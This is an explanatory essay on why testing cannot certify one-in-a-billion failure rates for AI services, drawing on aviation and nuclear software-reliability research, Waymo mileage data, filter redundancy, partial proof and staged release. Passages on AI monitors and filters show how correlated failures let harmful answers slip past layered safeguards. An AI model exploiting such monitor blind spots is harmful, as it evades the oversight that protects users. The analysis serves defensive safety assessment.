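The 3/n bound holds for any model, however its failures are distributed, as long as the trials are independent and the grader is reliable. A forecast is accurate only if the scores follow the assumed shape beyond the test, where the tester has no data. A margin of error on the fitted line would account for chance variation in the ten highest scores, but not for a line that bends or a kind of query the test missed.

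Even if every test query's failure probability were measured perfectly, the test could miss all of the hidden triggers in Srivastava's argument. So after 1,000 queries, a 95 percent upper bound that is valid for every model still can't be below about 0.3 percent.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* criticizes Jones and colleagues and Wu and Hilton for giving estimates without guarantees. Its method searches for harmful answers to a single prompt and adds up their exact probabilities. If the grader is right about each answer, the total is a lower bound on the true probability of harm for that prompt, but certification needs an upper bound.

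Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts depend on which queries are in the test, and that a test may be too small to reach the extreme tail. They suggest adding uncertainty estimates and checking which of the three extreme-value distributions fits best. They also point out that the main alternative, searching deliberately for failures, can find failures too rare to matter in practice, or miss common ones when it covers the wrong inputs.

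A forecast is therefore more useful as a warning than as permission to release a model. If it predicts that some query in the first day's traffic will fail half the time, the developer has a reason to investigate even though the model passed every test. A low forecast is weaker evidence, because it would be just as low if the tests had left out a kind of query that causes failures.

Jones and colleagues also suggest updating the forecast during deployment. After a day with 500 million queries, a forecast for the full year would extend only 365 times beyond the data, a ratio within the range they tested. But the developer would have to measure failure probabilities on real traffic, and the first day's users would already have faced the risk.

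## What do engineers of life-critical systems use when testing falls short?

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades before AI developers did. In civil aviation, a catastrophic failure is one that prevents a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely. Regulators require each such failure to be so unlikely that nobody expects it during the operating life of an aircraft type, which means a rate of about one in a billion per flight hour.

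### Where one in a billion comes from

Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, explains the figure with an aircraft type that has 100 planes. If each plane flies 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, the total exposure is about 10 million hours. Suppose hazard analysis finds ten possible catastrophic failures in each of ten subsystems. To keep the expected number of catastrophes at one or below, engineers have to hold each of the 100 kinds to

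1 / (10 million × 100) = 10^-9 per hour.

This is the earlier formula for the target rate, m/N, with m divided among 100 kinds of failure. If every kind occurred at exactly this rate, the fleet would have a 1 percent chance of each kind of catastrophe and a 63 percent chance of at least one.

Testing can't come close to demonstrating such a rate. Bishop (2013) reports in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that engineers often put the practical limit of testing at one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 hours. Airliners fly about 50 million hours a year worldwide. If each airliner had 100 critical systems, and each system failed catastrophically once in 10,000 hours, there would be 500,000 fatal accidents a year. Airliners actually have about 40 accidents a year from all causes, including pilot error. The systems are far more reliable than their tests could show,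 but engineers learned this only after the planes were in service.

### A test that takes 114 years

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

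A test of that length without a failure would give only 63 percent confidence, and reaching 95 percent would take three times as long. A target of one failure in a billion per hour is ten times less strict than one in a billion per ten-hour flight, but by the rule of three it still requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Butler and Finelli add that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. With ten copies, the test would take 34,000 years.

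Some engineers hoped to shorten the test with reliability-growth models. Testers run a program until it fails, fix the fault and continue. The model then extrapolates from the falling failure rate to estimate the latest version's rate without testing that version from scratch.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. In one, the failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to 0.08 percent as testers removed six bugs, and the fitted rate dropped by a factor of about four per bug. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only once in about 100 trillion inputs, so finding it at ten inputs a second would take 340,000 years. The other programs would need between 45,000 and 680,000 years. An ordinary clean test for the same target would take about 3.4 million years, so the model makes the test about ten times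 shorter in this example, but still far too long to run.

The improvement slows because testers find the most frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command-and-control system whose average time to failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose nearly 12-fold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

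### Are AI queries an exception?

Butler and Finelli did find one kind of system that testers could certify: one that receives inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. If R is the time it takes to test one input, K the number of inputs per hour in use, t the length of the mission in hours and P the allowed probability of failure, the expected time to the first failure in testing is

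R × K × t / P.

The table uses their ten-hour mission, an allowed probability of one in a billion and 0.1 seconds per test input.

| Inputs in real use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.1 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

They doubted that this would help with real-time systems. A flight-control computer receives at least ten inputs a second, and slower systems usually need more time for each input. Testers also have to check that every output is correct.

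A chatbot has some of the advantages of a slow system. Each new chat can start without any memory of earlier ones, and testers can run more copies of the model by adding computers, so they can run thousands of queries at once. The 3 billion short answers needed to bound the failure rate at one in a billion would take the example service six days at full capacity.

But a service that gets 500 million queries a day answers about 5,800 a second, and testers with the same computers can't go any faster. Showing by testing that the chance of any failure in a year is at most 1 percent would therefore still take nearly 300 years at full capacity.

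The exception does apply to a model that has few users but is used for something important. Suppose a hospital sends a model 1,000 short queries a day and wants at most a 1 percent chance of any failure in a year. The exposure is 365,000 queries, so the test requires 298 times as many, or about 109 million trials without a failure. At the prices used earlier, generating the answers would cost about $2.6 million. One percent of the large service's capacity could generate the answers in 22 days, but someone would still have to grade them.

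Agents fit the exception less well when their tasks depend on the outside world. If an agent spends a month negotiating with suppliers, testers can speed up the task only by simulating the suppliers, and the result depends on how realistic the simulation is.

About 20 years after their original paper on software dependability, Littlewood and Strigini reviewed the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They found that faster computers had made very large simulated tests feasible, but that doubts about the test software and the grader had then become more important.

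### Certification without a measured rate

In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no method could establish extremely low failure rates for complex software before it went into use. They argued that even if a team built software that met such a target, nobody would know until it had run for a very long time. Combining tests with other evidence, such as a company's record or the quality of its development process, would justify somewhat stronger claims than tests alone would, but not many times stronger.

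Aviation regulators do not require a measured failure rate for software. The industry's software guideline, DO-178B, says that the available methods for estimating the probability of remaining errors don't give enough confidence. It instead lists steps developers should take, with more steps for software whose failure would be worse. Rushby presents these requirements alongside the failure rates that regulators associate with each level of severity.

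| Worst effect of a software failure | Number of objectives | Associated failure rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 57 | 10^-5 |
| Hazardous | 65 | 10^-7 |
| Catastrophic | 66 | 10^-9 |

Rushby asks why eight more objectives should make software 100 times more reliable, and why one more should make it another 100 times more reliable. That last objective requires tests to exercise the program's code more thoroughly. Such tests don't run a random sample of real inputs, so they don't measure a failure rate.

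Littlewood and Strigini prefer to design the whole system so that no one has to make such a strong claim about the software. They cite British guidance for nuclear plants that barred engineers from assuming a failure probability below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. About 30,000 failure-free trials can support a claim at that limit with 95 percent confidence. The plant then needs separate protection to reach its overall target.

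Their 2011 review found that the basic problem remained and that some targets had become stricter. The protection system for a proposed British reactor had a target of one failure in a billion demands, compared with one in 10 million for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier. They also corrected a common misreading by other researchers, who had cited them for a fixed limit of one in 10,000 or 100,000. Their original claim was only that the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can practically collect.

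### What 270 million driverless miles show

Kalra and Paddock calculated in 2016 that 100 self-driving cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles without a death that their test requires.

Waymo, the successor to Google's self-driving project, reported in September 2026 that its analysis covered more than 270 million driverless miles through June. In a June post, Waymo (2026) had reported 220 million through March. At that pace, about 50 million miles a quarter, the cars would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months, and their total would have passed 275 million in July 2026.

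Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. An independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes of all kinds per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

Waymo's headline figures count deaths together with serious injuries. The evidence about deaths alone is much weaker, because even human drivers would cause few over this distance. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would average 2.9 deaths in 270 million miles. If Waymo had no deaths over that distance, the upper bound on its rate would be 1.11 per 100 million miles, slightly above the human rate. One death would raise the bound to 1.76.

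The choice of roads also affects the comparison. Waymo says its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about 185 crashes for Waymo and 1,026 for people. The human rate is then about 380 injury crashes per 100 million miles, roughly five times Kalra and Paddock's national figure of 77 reported injuries. Waymo's rate is about 68, so a comparison with the national figure would have hidden most of the improvement. The results also don't automatically apply to other roads. Analysts have pointed out that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

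Waymo got this evidence by carrying passengers, but Kalra and Paddock asked what a company could show before selling rides to the public. They recommended new test methods and regulations that can change as evidence accumulates. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Strigini's view that Kalra and Paddock's conclusion is right if accident-free driving is the only evidence of safety. Engineers therefore look for other evidence that can reduce the amount of testing needed.

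### Safeguards that fail together

One approach is to add safeguards and multiply their failure rates. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 queries, and two filters check every answer. Each filter misses 1 percent of the harmful answers. If the filters fail independently, both miss a given harmful answer one time in 10,000, and users receive one harmful answer per billion queries.

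Now suppose some harmful answers get past both filters for the same reason, perhaps because neither filter handles their language well. The table shows what happens at 500 million queries a day if each filter still misses 1 percent of harmful answers overall.

| Share of each filter's misses with a common cause | Harmful answers that both filters miss | Harmful answers reaching users each day |
|---|---|---|
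| None | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 |
| 1 percent | 2 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 10 percent | 11 in 10,000 | 5.4 |
| All | 100 in 10,000 | 50 |

If a tenth of each filter's misses have a common cause, the combined system's miss rate is about 11 times as high as it would be if the filters failed independently. Testing each filter separately would not reveal this, because each filter's miss rate is 1 percent in every row.

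Testing the filters together takes as much work as testing the whole system. To show that no more than one harmful answer in 10,000 gets past both filters, a tester needs about 30,000 harmful answers, and at least one filter must catch each one. The model produces one harmful answer in 100,000 queries, so collecting that many would take 3 billion queries. The rule of three gives the same number for certifying a failure rate of one in a billion by testing the whole system. Testers could write the harmful answers themselves, but they would then be assuming that the filters miss those as often as real ones.

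Butler and Finelli made this argument about critical software that separate teams write in several versions, with a majority vote deciding the output. If each of three versions independently fails once in a million runs, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion runs. A system that runs once a second would then have about a one-in-100-million chance of failing in an hour. If the failures aren't independent, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 percent.

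A long test can make assuming independence look much safer than it is. In another of their examples, each version fails once in 10,000 hours, while two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failures. Someone who then assumed independence would calculate a joint failure rate of three in 100 million hours, which is more than 300 times too low.

Knight and Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of the same program and ran them on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07 percent of the inputs, but the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

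This can happen even when the teams never talk to each other, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two versions each fail on 10 percent of a hard set of inputs and never fail on the rest. If the hard set makes up 1 percent of all inputs, each version fails once in 1,000 inputs. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail together once in a million inputs, but the actual rate is one in 10,000. An AI monitor could have the same problem if the prompts that are hard for the main model are also hard for the monitor.

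Extra safeguards can still help a great deal. Bishop suggests, based on studies, that using several separately written programs can reduce failures by up to a factor of 100. Human intervention under stress might add another factor of ten. These limits come from experience, so an engineer who wants to use them for a new system has to explain why they apply.

Rushby describes a case in which multiplying two probabilities is justified. A complex program does the main work, and a very simple monitor stops it before it does something dangerous. Engineers estimate the probability that the monitor has any fault at all, rather than how often it fails, and assume the worst, that a faulty monitor misses every dangerous action. Whether the monitor has a fault doesn't depend on the current input, so a hard input can't raise both the main program's chance of failing and the monitor's chance of having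 a fault.

The agent described earlier must make all its payments through a short program with a fixed limit. If the agent tries to exceed the limit once in 10,000 tasks, and engineers see a 1 percent chance that the program is faulty, the combined probability is one in a million. The real failure rate is zero if the program is correct and could be as high as one in 10,000 if it is faulty. The one-in-a-million figure is an average over the engineers' uncertainty, not the rate at which tasks will fail, so it is only as good as their reasons for the 1 percent.

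### Proving part of the problem away

Another approach is to prove that a program cannot fail on most inputs and test only the rest. If the remaining inputs have a share w of real use, and the program fails on a fraction r of them, its overall failure rate is w × r. For a target rate u, the number of clean trials falls from 3/u to

3w/u,

with all the trials drawn from the remaining inputs. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, work this out for a target of one in a billion.

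| Share of inputs not covered by the proof (w) | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| All | 3 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 in a billion | none |

This is the same saving as in the earlier chemical example, except that a proof replaces the assumption about the other queries.

Ray and Thakkar built a tool that combines proof and testing. In one of their examples, the tool proves in one step that a safety monitor gives the right answer for every input below 50. Those make up 99.43 percent of the monitor's inputs. The tool can't solve the formula that the monitor uses for larger inputs, so it samples only from those, and each sample is about 176 times as informative as one drawn from all inputs. The tool found the exact failure rate for 59 of 126 programs from a public collection.

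These programs were much simpler than a language model. The tool couldn't handle 158 of the 601 programs in the collection because they used features such as decimal numbers or pointers. A language model makes billions of calculations with decimal numbers for every word. A proof about a language model would also have to cover enormous sets of prompts at once, since a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens. Ray and Thakkar treat a program's random choices as extra inputs, so the proof would have to cover those too.

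Someone would also have to define the failure mathematically. That is possible for printing a stored password, but nobody has an exact definition of dangerous medical advice. If the definition is wrong, even a correct proof doesn't rule out the failure. Rushby believes that failures in safety-critical systems come mainly from mistaken requirements, which engineers then implement correctly. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collects data on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

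Partial proof is more practical when an ordinary program handles most of the queries. Suppose a bank's assistant uses a program to recognize common questions and send fixed replies, and passes only one query in 1,000 to a language model. If engineers can prove that the program and its replies are correct, 3 million answers from the model without a failure are enough to bound the whole assistant's failure rate at one in a billion.

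The bank would still need 3 million realistic queries of the kind that reach the model. If it receives a million queries a day, only 1,000 reach the model, so collecting 3 million would take about eight years. Ray and Thakkar avoid this delay by assuming that they know the probability of every input, which lets them sample directly from the inputs the proof doesn't cover.

### Using deployment as the test

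A developer can also release a system to a few users, watch for failures and expand gradually. Each user query then serves as a further test. The table shows a staged release of the example service, assuming that no failure occurs and that the developer would notice any that did.

| Stage completed | Total clean queries | 95% bound on the failure rate | Failures a day allowed at full traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
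| Tests before release | 3 million | 1 in a million | 500 |
| One day at 1 percent of traffic | 8 million | 3.7 in 10 million | 190 |
| One day at 10 percent | 58 million | 5.2 in 100 million | 26 |
| One day at full traffic | 558 million | 5.4 in a billion | 2.7 |
| 30 days at full traffic | 15 billion | 2 in 10 billion | 0.1 |
| One year at full traffic | 183 billion | 1.6 in 100 billion | 0.008 |

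The bound becomes about 60,000 times tighter in a year, far tighter than testing before release could make it. But even after a year without failures, the bound allows about three expected failures in the next year.

Early users bear most of the risk. If the true failure rate is one in a million, a full release would cause about 500 failures on the first day. A release to 1 percent of traffic would cause about five, with a 99.3 percent chance of at least one, so the developer would probably learn of the problem before expanding. This is a large improvement if the failure is a rude answer or a wrong payment the bank can reverse, but much less comforting if a single failure could kill many people.

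A more cautious developer could expand in smaller steps. If each stage has at most a tenth as many queries as the clean record so far, the bound allows only 0.3 expected failures per stage. Going from 3 million clean queries to 500 million would then take at least 54 stages. Doubling the record at each stage would take only eight stages, but the bound would allow three expected failures in each.

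The table also assumes the developer notices every failure, which is harder in deployment than in a test. If users report only one failure in 100 and the developer has no other way to find failures, 558 million queries without a report count as only about 5.6 million clean trials.

According to *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015), such operating records require perfect detection and unchanged inputs, and earlier events must also not affect the chance of the next failure. Software that returns to the same starting state after each use can often meet this last condition. A chatbot that starts fresh for every chat might meet it, but an agent that keeps notes from one task to the next probably would not.

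Ladkin gives an example of how a small difference in inputs can make a long operating record misleading. A particular combination of inputs switches some critical software into a hidden maintenance mode, in which it no longer does its normal job. The supplier's records may contain no such case, while a new customer's equipment occasionally sends that combination. The supplier's record would then be a poor guide to failures at the new site, even though the inputs were otherwise identical.

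### Limiting accidents through repair

Bishop's argument combines deployment with repair. A fault in software can cause failures only until someone fixes it, so the total number of failures may be small even if the failure rate is not. Suppose each failure gives engineers a probability p_fix of finding and fixing the fault. The fault then causes an average of 1/p_fix failures before it is gone. If a failure leads to an accident with probability p_acc, and the software starts with F dangerous faults, the expected number of accidents over its whole life is at most

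F × p_acc / p_fix.

The failure rate doesn't appear in this formula, because a rarer fault causes the same number of failures over a longer time. The formula assumes that operators stop using the system after each failure until engineers have tried to fix the fault, and that repairs add no new faults.

In Bishop's aviation example, the software has one dangerous fault, each failure has a 10 percent chance of leading engineers to fix it, and one failure in 1,000 causes an accident. The expected totals are ten failures and 0.01 accidents. If the fleet starts with a failure rate of one in 10,000 hours, grows by ten planes a month, and keeps flying during repairs that take three months, the expected totals rise to about 21 failures and 0.021 accidents. The chance that the software never causes an accident is still about 98 percent.

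Bishop divides the expected accidents by 16 million flight hours over five years and gets an average of 1.3 accidents per billion hours. His own formula for the fleet's flying time gives only about 7.9 million hours, so the average should be about 2.7 per billion. The corrected average is close to the aviation target and about 1/37 of what it would be without repairs.

Until engineers fix the fault, the accident rate is much higher than the average, at one per 10 million hours, or 100 times the target. Bishop acknowledges that regulators and safety standards don't accept this kind of argument. He suggests using it to support a claim that the software has no dangerous faults, in case that claim is wrong.

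The argument could also apply to an AI service. Suppose one kind of failure occurs once in 100 million queries, or five times a day at 500 million queries a day. If each failure has a 10 percent chance of leading to a successful fix, the developer needs an average of ten failures, or two days, to identify the problem. If the fix then takes three days, another 15 failures occur. The total is 25, compared with 1,825 in a year without a fix. With 100 such kinds of failure, the total would be 2,500. To rely on that figure, the developer would need some reason to believe there were no more than 100 kinds.

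The value of p_fix depends heavily on who sees the failure. A customer who loses money to a faulty payment will probably complain, but someone who wanted instructions for making a weapon and got them will not. If only one such answer in 1,000 leads to a fix, the model will give about 1,000 of them before the developer starts working on the problem, and there may be no safeguard outside the model to stop those answers from causing harm.
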